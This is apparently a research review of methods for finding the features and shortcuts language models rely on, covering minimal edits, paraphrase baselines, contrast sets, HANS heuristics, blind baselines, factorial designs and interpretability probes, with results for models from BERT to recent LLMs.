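A common check is to ask the model the same question twice, as *EQUITRIAGE* does with 500 cases. This check can show that an edit changed the answers by more than chance, but not that the intended feature caused the change. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, 14 effects exceeded the model's randomness, but 12 of them did not exceed the effect of a paraphrase. The two comparisons used different statistical tests, so the choice of baseline may not explain the whole difference.

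### Is the test too strict?

Yang and colleagues found so few effects that they checked whether their method could detect any. They swapped the patient's gender and asked the models, "Is this patient male?" The swap changed 87% of the smaller Llama model's answers and 96% of the larger one's, while paraphrases changed almost none.

They also raised the patient's age by one year, an edit that shouldn't matter, and asked the same question. For the smaller model, four of the five measures showed no significant effect and the fifth was borderline (p = 0.046). The larger model showed no effect. The method therefore detects a very strong effect and seldom reports one where none should exist, but these two checks don't show whether it would detect a weak effect.

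For weak effects, the choice of measure matters a great deal. A flip rate counts only changes of answer. If the probability of "yes" falls from 95% to 85%, the answer is still "yes", although the odds have fallen from 19 to 1 to less than 6 to 1. Measures based on the probabilities register this change. One of them is the Kullback-Leibler divergence,

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(k) log [ P(k) / Q(k) ]

where P(k) and Q(k) are the probabilities of answer *k* before and after the edit. It is zero if nothing changes, and about 0.05 in this example. Researchers can calculate it for each item, once for the targeted edit and once for the paraphrase, and test whether the targeted edit usually moves the probabilities further. In simulations with effects of known size, such measures detected moderate effects that flip rates and mutual information nearly always missed.

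### A small effect in a consistent direction

The Kullback-Leibler divergence measures how far the probabilities moved, but not in which direction. Direction was decisive when Yang and colleagues turned to Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies. They asked two Qwen3 models whether each of 4,472 people was a professor or a nurse, and measured the log-odds of "professor":

y = log [ p(professor) / p(nurse) ]

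They then swapped the gender in each biography and fitted the equation

Δ = β d + ε

where Δ is the difference in log-odds between the swapped biography and its baseline, *d* is +1 for a swap to female and −1 for a swap to male, and ε is whatever the direction of the swap doesn't explain. The estimate of β was about −0.5 for both models. Swapping a biography to female therefore multiplied the odds of "professor" by about 0.6.

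Hardly any answers flipped, because the models were very confident about most biographies. The share that flipped was only 0.6 to 0.7 percentage points higher for gender swaps than for paraphrases. If the log-odds of "professor" over "nurse" are 15, the model gives "professor" over three million times the probability of "nurse". Lowering the log-odds to 14.5 still leaves a ratio of about two million. If the two occupations were equally likely, the same shift would lower the probability of "professor" from 50% to 38%.

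Such a small shift can stand out because paraphrases should move some biographies toward "professor" and others toward "nurse", so their effects largely cancel in the average. Swapping gendered words to female ones moved the average in one direction, as the researchers had predicted. This is good evidence that the models associate gendered words with the two professions, although the result is an average over the particular words swapped.

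The direction of effects is also a reason for caution about another result from Yang and colleagues. They used 70 scenarios from DiscrimEval, in which a model recommends for or against a decision about a person. The person was originally a white 60-year-old man, and they changed his gender, race or age. On the larger Llama model, describing him as Black raised the log-odds of "yes" by 1.00 on average, but none of the 14 demographic changes had a significantly larger effect than a matched paraphrase.

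The original DiscrimEval study tested Claude 2.0, so the new result doesn't contradict it. The new tests measured only how far the answers moved, not in which direction, but all four changes of race and both changes of gender raised the average log-odds of "yes" on both models. If paraphrases push the answers equally often toward "yes" and "no", a test of direction could find an effect that the tests of size missed.

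### What a non-significant result means

Gender may affect a model's answers even if a gender swap changes no more of them than a paraphrase does. The medical experiments were small. If a swap and a paraphrase each change about 10% of the answers to 100 independent cases, the difference between the two rates has a standard error of about 4 percentage points, so researchers would usually miss a real excess of 5 points.

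Paraphrases may also change the meaning. A "fairly intense" ache could sound worse than a "somewhat intense" one, and a doctor might reasonably respond differently. The baseline then includes some justified changes of answer, so the targeted edit needs a larger effect to exceed it. As a result, the test gives fewer false alarms but misses more real effects.

The comparison also doesn't show whether the model treats men and women alike. If 15% of diagnoses change with the patient's gender, many patients would get different advice as women than as men, even if a paraphrase would change as many diagnoses. That is a problem for anyone who relies on the model, but the solution may be to make the model less sensitive to wording in general.

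### Cancelling the editor's side effects

A paraphrase baseline estimates how much change to expect from rewording. In *RATE*, Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024) instead try to remove the unwanted changes. They study reward models, which score answers, and have a language model rewrite an answer to change one attribute, such as its sentiment. The language model often makes other changes too, such as correcting typos. So they have it rewrite the new version back to the original sentiment, and compare the two rewrites.

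Suppose a negative film review with typos scores 0, making the sentiment positive adds 1.0, and correcting the typos adds 0.3.

| Version | Sentiment | Typing errors | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Negative | Yes | 0 |
| First rewrite | Positive | No | 1.3 |
| Second rewrite | Negative | No | 0.3 |

The scores of the original and the first rewrite differ by 1.3, which includes the effect of the corrections. The scores of the two rewrites differ by 1.0, which is the effect of sentiment. Reber and colleagues prove that comparing the two rewrites gives the correct effect on average if the side effects don't depend on the direction of the rewrite and their influence on the score adds to that of the attribute.

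Rewriting a text twice can remove the effects of an editor's habits, but not differences that always accompany the feature. If "she" and "he" differ in frequency, changing the gender always changes the word frequency too, so the second rewrite doesn't cancel the difference. The problem of compound treatments therefore remains for features that only a few words can express.

### An edit that seemed to measure memory

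In another case from 2026, a side effect of the edit accounted for the whole result. Researchers sometimes test whether a sentence was in a model's training data by changing one word. If the model assigns a higher probability to the original, they may conclude that it memorized the sentence. In *Detectable Only Where It Is Confounded*, Nik Khah (2026) tested this method on the OLMo-2 models. Their main training data is public, so anyone can count how often a sentence appears in it.

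One test used sentences from six novels, replacing one word in each with a near-synonym, such as "house" with "cottage", and checking that the edited sentence didn't appear in the data. In 92 such pairs, the original was more probable 92% to 100% of the time, by a median of about 0.4 nats (natural-log units) per token. This means each token of the original was about 1.5 times as probable on average, which makes a 15-token sentence about 400 times as probable as its edited version.

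A memory test based on these comparisons would be right more than nine times out of ten. But if memory caused the gap in probability between the original and edited sentences, the gap should grow with the number of copies in the training data. For the models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, it was no larger for sentences with hundreds of copies than for those with fewer than ten. Nik Khah concludes that the gap measures how well a word fits. For example, "quite a week" is more probable than "rather a week" because Jane Austen's word fits better than the editor's. The edit produced a sentence that was not in the training data, but it also made the sentence less natural.

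Memorization may still explain part of the gap. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the gap rose from 0.33 with fewer than ten copies to 0.57 with hundreds, but the uncertainty is too large to be sure of the increase. For twelve famous lines, most of which appear about a thousand times or more, the gap grew with model size, from 0.55 to 0.79 to 0.93. Larger models memorize more, so memorization probably contributes to the gap for these lines.

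The choice of comparison sentences also affected how well the famous lines could be told apart. The smallest model's probabilities separated them from their edited versions with a score of 0.83, where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation. When Nik Khah compared the same lines with newly written sentences instead, the score rose to 0.94.

Edits in contrast sets can also change more than the intended feature. The original items often come from ordinary text, which a researcher then edits, so a model may do worse on the edited items partly because they are less natural.

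### Edits that should change the answer

The gender swaps in MedPerturb don't change the correct answer, so every time the model changes its answer counts against it. Most edits in a contrast set do change the correct answer, and the model should switch to the new correct one. A switch alone is weak evidence that the model understood the edit, because rewording can also change its answer and the new answer may be wrong.

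A matched paraphrase can also help if researchers count switches to the expected answer instead of all flips. The next table shows this with two imaginary models that correctly labelled 100 NLI pairs as entailment. One edit of each pair makes "contradiction" correct, while a paraphrase of the same size leaves "entailment" correct.

| Model and version | Entailment | Neutral | Contradiction |
|---|---|---|---|
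| Model A, edited | 60 | 5 | 35 |
| Model A, paraphrased | 92 | 5 | 3 |
| Model B, edited | 60 | 20 | 20 |
| Model B, paraphrased | 62 | 20 | 18 |

Both models change their answers on 40 edited pairs. Model A switches to "contradiction" on 32 more pairs after the edit than after the paraphrase, but Model B does so on only 2 more, so we would expect rewording alone to produce most of Model B's 20 correct answers.

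If the model's probabilities are available, researchers can measure the same thing more precisely by calculating log [ p(new label) / p(old label) ] for the edited item and subtracting the same log ratio for the paraphrase. The signed measure that worked for the biographies suits contrast sets well because every label-changing edit has an expected direction.

The baseline also helps to interpret failures. In Gardner and colleagues' experiment with film reviews, the model's accuracy was about 10 points lower on the edited reviews. If its accuracy had also fallen by 4 points on matched paraphrases with unchanged labels, rewording could account for that part of the loss. In a task with three labels, the model's choice of wrong answer also matters. Keeping the old label suggests that the model missed the change, while switching to the third label may only mean that it is unstable.

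An ordinary paraphrase can't rule out a shortcut based on a word that the edit adds. If the premise describes a man with glasses and an editor changes "The man wears glasses" to "The man does not wear glasses", a model that relies only on "not" will still give the correct answer, "contradiction". A better control would add "not" without changing the correct answer, as in "The man is not without glasses".

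## How many contrasts does it take to identify the features a model depends on?

No fixed number of contrasts is enough in general, because the number needed depends on which explanations researchers consider. If they list in advance the rules a model might be using, a few well-chosen kinds of test item can distinguish those rules. The same items can't exclude a rule that nobody listed, and they may miss features that matter only in combination.

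### Telling listed rules apart

The next table shows what four rules predict for pairs where entailment is the wrong answer, assuming that a model following a heuristic answers "not entailment" whenever the heuristic doesn't apply. In the MNLI pairs, the hypothesis has at least one word that the premise lacks.

| Rule | HANS: lexical overlap | HANS: subsequence | HANS: constituent | Ordinary MNLI pair |
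|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexical-overlap heuristic | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment | Not entailment |
| Subsequence heuristic | Not entailment | Entailment | Entailment | Not entailment |
| Constituent heuristic | Not entailment | Not entailment | Entailment | Not entailment |
| Always answer "entailment" | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment | Entailment |

No two rows are the same, so if a model consistently followed one of these rules, its results would show which one. Without the MNLI column, the first and last rows would be identical.

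Suppose a model answers "entailment" whenever both sentences are short. Most HANS sentences are short and many MNLI sentences are longer, so its answers would look much like those of the lexical-overlap heuristic. We could separate the two rules with a short pair that shares no content words, such as "The doctor slept" and "The lawyer danced", but that only deals with sentence length. With two possible answers, four kinds of item can produce at most 2⁴ = 16 different rows, while the number of possible rules is unlimited, so some rules must share a row.

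Mixtures of rules are harder. Suppose a model follows the four rules on shares *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* of all items, in the order of the table, and answers correctly on the rest. The rates at which it wrongly answers "entailment" in the four columns are then

- lexical overlap: a + d
- subsequence: a + b + d
- constituent: a + b + c + d
- MNLI: d

We can solve these equations for the four shares. For example, *c* is the constituent rate minus the subsequence rate. For the BERT model in the original HANS study, these rates were 84% and 96%, so *c* would be −12%. A share can't be negative, so BERT wasn't following a fixed mixture of these rules.

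Even when the shares are plausible, they don't show when the model uses each rule. A model that is wrong on half of the items in every HANS column may apply the lexical-overlap heuristic unpredictably, or only to sentences with certain verbs. To find out which, researchers would have to vary the verbs too.

### A theorem about independent changes

In *One Perturbation Is Not Enough*, Khanbayov, Sohail and colleagues (2026) work out how many contrasts are necessary in a simpler setting, where the inputs are numbers. They asked vision-language models, which take both images and text, to estimate the speed of a droplet falling past a ruler in a video. The answer should depend on how many pixels the droplet moves, the ruler's scale in millimetres per pixel, and the frame rate.

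Their theorem concerns systems whose output is a product of powers of the inputs v₁ to vₙ:

output = κ × v₁^θ₁ × v₂^θ₂ × ... × vₙ^θₙ

The exponent θᵢ measures how strongly the output depends on input *i*, and it is 0 if the system ignores that input. If researchers multiply each input vᵢ by a factor aᵢ, and *r* is the new output divided by the old one, then

log r = θ₁ log a₁ + θ₂ log a₂ + ... + θₙ log aₙ

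Each change to the inputs gives one equation with *n* unknown exponents. Solving for all of them takes *n* equations, none of which follows from the others. So researchers need at least *n* independent changes to find out how a system uses *n* inputs.

When the frame rate is fixed, speed is proportional to the product of two inputs, the pixels moved and the millimetres per pixel, so a correct system has exponents (θ₁, θ₂) = (1, 1). Relabelling the ruler so that its marks stand for twice the length multiplies the output by 2^θ₂. Enlarging the whole frame, ruler included, to twice its size doubles the pixels moved but halves the millimetres per pixel, so it multiplies the output by 2^(θ₁ − θ₂).

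| System | Exponents | Output after relabelling the ruler | Output after enlarging the frame |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses both inputs | (1, 1) | × 2 | × 1 |
| Tracks the droplet, ignores the ruler | (1, 0) | × 1 | × 2 |
| Always gives the same answer | (0, 0) | × 1 | × 1 |

Relabelling the ruler can't by itself distinguish a system that ignores the ruler from one that ignores the whole video, and enlarging the video can't by itself distinguish the correct system from one that always gives the same answer. We can calculate the two exponents if we make both changes.

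A larger version of the same change doesn't help, because relabelling the ruler by a factor of 8 multiplies the output by 8^θ₂, which again depends only on θ₂. Testing a second size does, however, show whether the exponent is fixed.

Khanbayov and colleagues ran all three kinds of change on only one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, and the theorem doesn't cover it because its exponent wasn't fixed. Halving the ruler's scale multiplied the model's answers by 0.794 on average, which implies an exponent of +0.33. Doubling the scale multiplied them by 0.808, which implies an exponent of −0.31.

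That family is narrow, because the inputs and the output have to be positive numbers and the logarithm of the output has to be a weighted sum of the logarithms of the inputs. Khanbayov and colleagues prove that, apart from mathematically pathological cases, these are the only systems for which *r* doesn't depend on the starting values. If a system adds two inputs, for example, doubling the second multiplies the output by 1.5 when both start at 1, but by only about 1.01 when the first starts at 100 and the second at 1.

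The theorem therefore applies to text only by analogy, because words can't be multiplied by numbers, but the analogy is useful. If a model gives the same answer after "not" is removed from the hypothesis, it may be ignoring negation or the whole hypothesis. Repeating the test with "never" and "nobody" won't distinguish these explanations, but changing the hypothesis's verb might.

### What a system could score without looking

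Researchers also need to know what score a system could get without using the input being tested. Khanbayov and colleagues call such a system "blind". As well as the droplet's speed, they asked the models what length the ruler's marks represented, and accepted answers within 10%. Each clip came in three versions, with the ruler's scale unchanged, halved or doubled. A system that doesn't use the ruler can get one version in three right by giving the same length every time.

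They prove that no blind strategy can score above one third on average, even if it guesses at random. The proof requires that no single answer is close enough to count as correct for two versions, and that nothing else in the input indicates which version the model was given. In general, the limit is the share of the most common version. If 60% of the clips had shown the original scale, a blind system could have scored 60%.

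The three models scored far below the limit, with 0 of 243, 1 of 240 and 0 of 243 answers correct. The original marks were a sixteenth of an inch (about 1.59 millimetres) apart, but the models nearly always answered 0.5 or 1 millimetre, whichever version they saw. The researchers then told the models to ignore the video and report the original value. All three did so every time and scored exactly one third, higher than when they were asked to read the ruler.

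A score of one third would therefore not have been evidence that a model read the ruler. A score of zero doesn't show that a model ignored the ruler, because a model that misread the marks could also score zero. The answers hardly changed between versions, which is better evidence that models ignored the ruler. The limit also affects how many answers researchers need. With 243 independent answers, a model would need a true accuracy of about 41% for a standard test to have an 80% chance of showing that it beats one third.

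We can calculate a similar limit for NLI. The best possible score for a system that sees only the hypothesis *h* is

Σ p(h) × max p(l | h)

where the sum covers all hypotheses, p(h) is the share of items with hypothesis *h*, and the maximum is over the labels *l*. If every hypothesis appears equally often with each of the three labels, the limit is one third. If every hypothesis appears only once, the limit is 100%, because a system could in principle know the label for each one. This is a good reason to edit the premise and reuse the hypothesis. The hypothesis-only classifier that got 67% of SNLI right shows what one blind system achieved, but a better one could score higher.

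### Features that matter only in combination

Changing one feature at a time can miss a feature that the model depends on. For example, an imaginary model answers "contradiction" if the hypothesis contains "sleeping" or a negation, both of which are cues for contradiction in SNLI. If the premise is "A woman is cooking in her kitchen" and the hypotheses are about her brother, the correct answer is always "neutral".

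| | "sleeping" | "reading" |
|---|---|---|
| **With negation** | Her brother isn't sleeping upstairs. → Contradiction | Her brother isn't reading upstairs. → Contradiction |
| **Without negation** | Her brother is sleeping upstairs. → Contradiction | Her brother is reading upstairs. → Neutral |

Suppose a model answers "contradiction" only when a sentence contains a negation or the word "sleeping". A researcher starts with "Her brother isn't sleeping upstairs". Removing the negation doesn't change the answer, and neither does replacing "sleeping" with "reading", so the researcher would wrongly conclude that the model depends on neither cue. The researcher has to change both at once to see the dependence. The result also depends on the starting sentence, because a researcher who started with "Her brother is reading upstairs" would have found both cues with single edits.

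A design that tests every combination of features, like this table, is called a **factorial design**. If *y* is the log-odds of "contradiction", and its two subscripts show whether the negation and "sleeping" are present (1) or absent (0), then the interaction between them is

I = y₁₁ − y₁₀ − y₀₁ + y₀₀

The interaction is zero if each cue has the same effect whether or not the other is present. Suppose the log-odds *y* are 4 with both cues, 3 with either one alone and −3 with neither. Removing one cue when both are present lowers the log-odds by 1, but removing both lowers them by 7, so the interaction is −5. Measuring log-odds would show that each cue has some effect, but the single edits would still greatly understate it.

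Interactions can also be part of doing a task correctly. In the earlier film reviews, adding "not" should make "good" negative and "bad" positive, so "not" has an average effect of zero even for a model that handles negation perfectly.

Factorial designs quickly become too large to write by hand. Testing ten features that are each present or absent takes 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions of an item, while changing them one at a time takes 11. A compromise is to include the original, each single change and each pair of changes, which takes 1 + 10 + 45 = 56 versions. That is enough to measure all interactions between two features, but not those among three or more.

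Some combinations of features also can't exist. The three HANS heuristics are nested, so only four of the eight combinations of their features are possible. Researchers therefore can't test how the model treats a constituent without word overlap.

### Searching for shortcuts nobody listed

Instead of relying on people to think of every shortcut, researchers can search for them automatically. Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, describe a method that does this in four steps:

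1. **Propose.** GPT-4o reads small batches of training examples without their labels and suggests surface patterns. It writes each one as a line of code that returns true or false, such as a check for "no" or "not" in the hypothesis.
2. **Filter.** A program runs the code on the examples and keeps patterns that predict a label. The correlation has to hold in a second part of the data as well.
3. **Screen.** The researchers check whether the trained model predicts the associated label too often when the pattern is present but the correct label is different.
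4. **Intervene.** GPT-4o edits examples to remove the pattern while preserving the correct label. The code confirms that the pattern is gone, and another model, Qwen3-32B, checks the label. The pattern counts as a shortcut if the edits lower the model's probability for the associated label by more than 3 percentage points on average and the change is statistically significant.

GPT-4o proposed 625 patterns for MNLI. After the program removed duplicates and faulty code, 172 were left, and the researchers kept ten. BERT passed the final test for nine of them and RoBERTa for six. In the table, the odds ratio is the odds of the label when the pattern is present, divided by the odds when it is absent.

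| Pattern | Associated label | Odds ratio | BERT uses it | RoBERTa uses it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More than half the words overlap | Entailment | 3.2 | Yes | Yes |
| Negation in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 2.9 | Yes | Yes |
| Hypothesis over 1.5 times as long as the premise | Neutral | 3.3 | Yes | Yes |
| "There", "was", "is" or "are" in the premise, "no" or "none" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 5.4 | Yes | No |
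| "Always", "all" or "every" in the premise, "never", "none" or "no" in the hypothesis | Contradiction | 10.0 | No | No |

The test in the last row was probably too small to show whether the models use this pattern, since it had only 27 usable examples. The edits lowered the probability by 7.4 points, more than for two patterns that passed, but Ravuru and Srivastava estimate that the test had only a 34% chance of detecting an effect of that size. The result is therefore weak evidence for their interpretation, which is that a strong correlation in the data doesn't mean that a model uses it.

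RoBERTa's results for negation are also puzzling. Removing negation affected RoBERTa in general but had no detectable effect on pairs with the fourth pattern, even though these pairs all have a negation in the hypothesis and therefore have the second pattern too. The effect of negation may depend on the premise, which would be an interaction, or the difference may be due to chance.

The edits may explain part of the effect. A reviewer checked 50 of the accepted MNLI edits and found that 45 had kept their correct label. If the label changed in 10% of the edits, even a perfect model's average probability for the old label would fall by about 10 points, and the reported falls were 7 to 15 points. But the other five were borderline, and the reviewer would have accepted all of them under a more lenient standard. A matched paraphrase would help show how much of the fall comes from rewording.

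When several patterns occur in the same example, GPT-4o removes them together. This helps detect two cues that can each produce the answer alone, as in the example about the brother, but it doesn't show which of them mattered. In a dataset of toxic comments, BERT passed the test for all ten patterns when the edits removed them together, but it did not pass for exclamations such as interjections when the edits removed one pattern and kept the others.

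Ravuru and Srivastava also used the patterns to retrain the models. In the method that worked best on HANS, a small model learns to predict the label from the patterns alone, and the main model learns what the small one misses. The method also gives more weight to examples in which a pattern occurs with an unusual label. The table gives the mean and standard deviation of accuracy on non-entailed HANS pairs over three training runs.

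| Model | Lexical overlap | Subsequence | Constituent |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, ordinary training | 9.5 ± 9.8 | 1.4 ± 1.2 | 5.3 ± 0.9 |
| BERT, retrained | 55.5 ± 18.5 | 19.3 ± 5.3 | 34.7 ± 0.9 |
| RoBERTa, ordinary training | 80.5 ± 5.5 | 30.2 ± 6.7 | 40.7 ± 4.4 |
| RoBERTa, retrained | 90.2 ± 3.4 | 39.8 ± 6.8 | 55.2 ± 3.8 |

BERT improves a lot, but the size of the improvement on the lexical-overlap pairs is very uncertain, because there were only three runs and the standard deviation was 18.5 points. BERT still accepts about four in five of the wrong subsequences. Either the retraining only weakened its reliance on overlap, or BERT uses something that isn't among the ten patterns.

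An automatic search lengthens the list of candidate shortcuts but can't show that the list is complete. UNMASK can only find patterns that fit in a line of code and predict a label in the training data, so it misses shortcuts based on topic, style or meaning. In one set of answers that people had compared for quality, none of 95 candidate patterns passed the filter. The researchers acknowledge that there may have been no surface shortcut to find, or only ones that the code couldn't express. UNMASK's success in finding word overlap and negation is also less impressive because GPT-4o has probably read papers about both.

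### Does looking inside the model solve the problem?

Access to a model's internals can reveal shortcuts that nobody thought to test. In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, for example, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies. All the professors in the training data were male and all the nurses were female, so profession and gender predicted the labels equally well. They then used a sparse autoencoder to break down the language model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing a text. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents the activations as a combination of features, only a few of which are active at a time.

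The researchers inspected the features that affected the classifier's output and switched off those that seemed to concern gender. The classifier then became much better at recognizing profession in biographies balanced so that gender didn't predict profession. The researchers didn't need to write gender-swapped biographies or guess in advance that gender was the problem. But a person still had to decide what each feature represented, and the researchers needed the balanced biographies to confirm that the change had worked.

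Finding information inside a model also doesn't show that the model uses it. Researchers often look for information with a probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a probe that detects whether a statement is true, using Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, which they had told to answer deceptively. They used a sparse autoencoder to rank the model's features by how closely each one aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to it. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

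They then removed 16 features at a time and counted how often the model's answer changed.

| What the researchers removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| 16 features near the top of both rankings | 12.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and activation together | 17.6% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

Removing the probe's whole direction from the activations changed about 18% of the answers, so the probe had found something the model uses. But the features most aligned with the probe weren't necessarily the ones responsible. Taking into account how strongly each feature was active identified the important ones much better. Tiwari and colleagues tested only one model, layer and main probe, so it isn't clear how general the result is.

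Another approach is to give each input feature a score for its contribution to a particular output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients are two popular methods of this kind. In both, the scores add up to the difference between the model's output and its output on some baseline input. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for sufficiently flexible models, including typical neural networks, scores with this property and one other that both methods share can be no better than guessing for predicting what happens when a feature changes.

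A model with a single input shows why. The functions f(x) = x and g(x) = 3x − 2x² both equal 0 at the baseline, x = 0, and 1 at the actual input, x = 1, so the feature's score is 1 for both. But running the models at x = 1.1 distinguishes them, because f rises to 1.1 and g falls to 0.88. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know about a model and querying it repeatedly, which is also what researchers do with minimal edits.

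*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that internal methods also have an identifiability problem. The title refers to a 2009 study in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people, and found "significant" brain activity because they hadn't corrected for the number of tests. In a similar experiment described in the paper, probes on every layer of BERT predicted the sentiment of film reviews better than chance, but so did probes on copies of BERT with random weights. Compared with 100 random copies, no layer of the trained model gave significantly better predictions.

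The random copies serve the same purpose as a blind baseline. They have learned nothing about sentiment, but their activations still depend on the words in the review, so a probe can learn from them. The result shows that beating chance is too low a standard for a probe. It doesn't show that the trained BERT has no representation of sentiment, since its advantage over the random copies seemed to grow in the later layers.

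Switching off parts of a network avoids the problem of reading information that the model doesn't use, but it can fail in the same way as single edits to a text. If two components can each produce the same answer alone, switching off only one changes nothing, just as removing only "isn't" or "sleeping" did. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* calls this overdetermination and recommends more varied and targeted interventions. These are easier to carry out in a network than in a text, because researchers can set any activation to any value without writing a natural sentence. But a large network has far more components than a sentence has words, so there are many more possible explanations to tell apart.

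## Do current language models still fail these tests, and what does passing them show?

Current language models do well on some older tests but fail newer ones built on the same principle. For other older tests, including HANS, most published scores come from models that are several years old. A model may pass a test because it doesn't use the shortcut being tested, because it was trained on the test items, or because it uses the shortcut only on inputs that the test doesn't cover.

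### Fine-tuned models in 2023

*Whispers of Doubt Amidst Echoes of Triumph in NLP Robustness* (Gupta, Rajendhran and colleagues, 2023) examined whether bigger and better models still fail challenge sets. The researchers fine-tuned 19 models with 60 million to 13 billion parameters and tested them on challenge sets from recent papers. For each set, they report the best score among the models that got at least 85% on ordinary test data.

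The best score was 98.9% on the lexical-overlap part of HANS, but only 70.3% on the subsequence part and 71.2% on the constituent part. A model that labels every hypothesis as entailed would get 50% on those two parts. The best score on the PAWS pairs made from Quora questions was 50.9%.

The training data also mattered. When the researchers trained the 11-billion-parameter T5 model on WANLI, a higher-quality inference dataset, it did about as well on every part of HANS as on WANLI's own test items, of which it got only 78.3% right.

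Given an instruction and eight worked examples, Flan-T5-11B had much higher contrast consistency than the models of 2020 on four datasets, but its consistency was still low on all of them except the film reviews. On BoolQ and DROP, higher accuracy didn't bring higher consistency. Having the model reason step by step didn't improve consistency on any dataset. The newer Llama-2 and Tülu-2 were less consistent on average. These results don't show how models from 2025 or 2026 would do on the same sets.

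### Prompted models in 2024

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do LLMs Overcome Shortcut Learning?*, tested eight models by prompting them, without further training. The table shows some of their results as percentages of correct answers. The entailment column gives the range over the three parts of HANS.

| Model and prompt | MNLI | HANS, entailment | Non-entailment: overlap | Non-entailment: subsequence | Non-entailment: constituent |
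|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, no examples | 85.6 | 96–97 | 100.0 | 73.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, step by step | 81.3 | 94–98 | 100.0 | 61.3 | 94.0 |
| Gemini-Pro, no examples | 76.2 | 78–89 | 97.7 | 48.6 | 47.2 |
| Llama-2-70B, no examples | 57.7 | 62–78 | 40.7 | 53.8 | 34.9 |
| Llama-2-70B, three examples | 57.8 | 100 | 3.6 | 3.1 | 1.6 |
| ChatGLM3-6B, three examples | 35.6 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

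ChatGLM3 and Llama-2, in the last two rows, have similar results on HANS but different scores on MNLI. ChatGLM3 got 35.6% on a balanced sample of MNLI, about what a model would get by always answering "entailment", so its zeros on HANS don't show that it relied on overlap. Llama-2 scored much higher on MNLI, so it is more likely to have been using one of the HANS heuristics.

Llama-2's results also depended heavily on the prompt. It got 40.7% of the non-entailed overlap pairs right without examples, but only 3.6% with three examples from MNLI. A prompted model's score therefore reflects both the model and its prompt.

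GPT-4 did well on HANS but not on a test of negation. Yuan and colleagues added one of six phrases, such as "and green is not red", to each MNLI hypothesis, and GPT-4's accuracy fell from 85.6% to 54.3%. GPT-4 may have been right to reject some of these hypotheses, because two of the phrases, "and nothing comes from nothing" and "and history never change", aren't necessarily true. But only a third of the pairs were entailments, and a third of those would have received one of these two phrases, so rejecting all of them would account for at most about 11 points of the 31-point drop.

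### HANS scores from 2025 and 2026

Newer HANS scores are scarce and hard to compare. *C2PO* (2025) reports that GPT-4 got 65.1% on HANS, while the six HANS scores in the table's first row average about 90%. The two studies may have used different prompts or versions of GPT-4.

*C2PO* also applies its method of reducing shortcut use to a DeepSeek model. The resulting model scored 99.6% on HANS but only 65.9% on MNLI, where GPT-4 scored 80.1%. Its almost perfect score on the challenge set therefore didn't mean it was better at inference in general.

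*Task-Level Natural Language Priors as Learning Signals for Low-Resource LLM Training* (2026) fine-tuned LLaMA and Qwen models on a small part of MNLI. The models got 39.2% and 45.1% of the non-entailed HANS pairs right, and a new training method raised this to 47.5% and 50.3%. Both models are newer than BERT, but the results may reflect the small amount of training data, and the results don't show how the same models would do when prompted.

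Other work from 2026 relies on older models. Ravuru and Srivastava report HANS results for BERT and RoBERTa. In *LLM and Human Modes of Representation*, Lappin (2026) concludes that language models are still well behind people at inference across different domains, but the evidence he reviews comes from BERT and related models, Llama-2 and Mistral. None of these studies tested a frontier model from 2025 or 2026 on HANS, so they don't show whether such models use its three heuristics.

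### Plausible and implausible sentences

Tests of a related shortcut, judging a sentence by whether it sounds plausible, do cover models from 2025. *Understanding Syllogistic Reasoning in LLMs from Formal and Natural Language Perspectives* (2025) tested 14 models on short logical arguments that varied in whether the conclusion followed from the premises and whether it was believable. For example, "All flowers need water, roses need water, so roses are flowers" has a believable conclusion that doesn't follow from the premises.

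Gemini 2.5 Flash's answers matched validity 99.6% of the time and believability about 52% of the time. Since nearly all its answers matched validity, validity and believability must agree on about 52% of the items. A model that went only by believability would therefore have scored about 52% on validity, so Gemini evidently didn't rely on believability here. Any model that judged validity correctly would also match believability about 52% of the time, though the paper treats that figure as a weakness in judging plausibility.

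Models did worse on more complicated sentences. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model*, Madhusudan, Chen and Emami (2025) wrote 360 sentences with nested clauses, such as "The cat that the dog chased meowed". Half describe plausible events and half implausible ones, such as a mailman seating a waiter who delivers mail. The researchers asked questions like "Who seated the waiter?", which a model can answer from the sentence's structure whether or not the event is plausible.

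Without reasoning modes, DeepSeek-V3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash answered about 80% of questions correctly when sentences had one nested clause, and between 24% and 52% when they had six. Accuracy was similar on plausible and implausible sentences with one or two nested clauses. With three or more, it was higher on plausible sentences, and the average difference was over 9 percentage points with six. But on questions about the consequences of an action, the models did better with implausible sentences. Reasoning modes improved accuracy but didn't remove all errors.

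The widening gap suggests that models fall back on plausibility when the structure becomes hard to follow. But the paired sentences have the same structure and different words, so they aren't minimal pairs. The implausible ones contain rare verbs, such as "echolocated" and "trumpeted at", which could also make them harder.

### Comparing two quantities by surface cues

A model may have the information it needs and still use a shortcut. Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, studied this with questions such as "Which river is longer, the Danube or the Nile?" They also asked the model for each river's length separately, to check whether its choice agreed with the lengths it gave.

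The study tested ten open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters, from the Llama 3, OLMo 2, Qwen3 and Mistral families. The questions covered ten quantities, including the heights of buildings, the populations of cities and the heat of chilli peppers. Each pair appeared in six wordings and in both orders.

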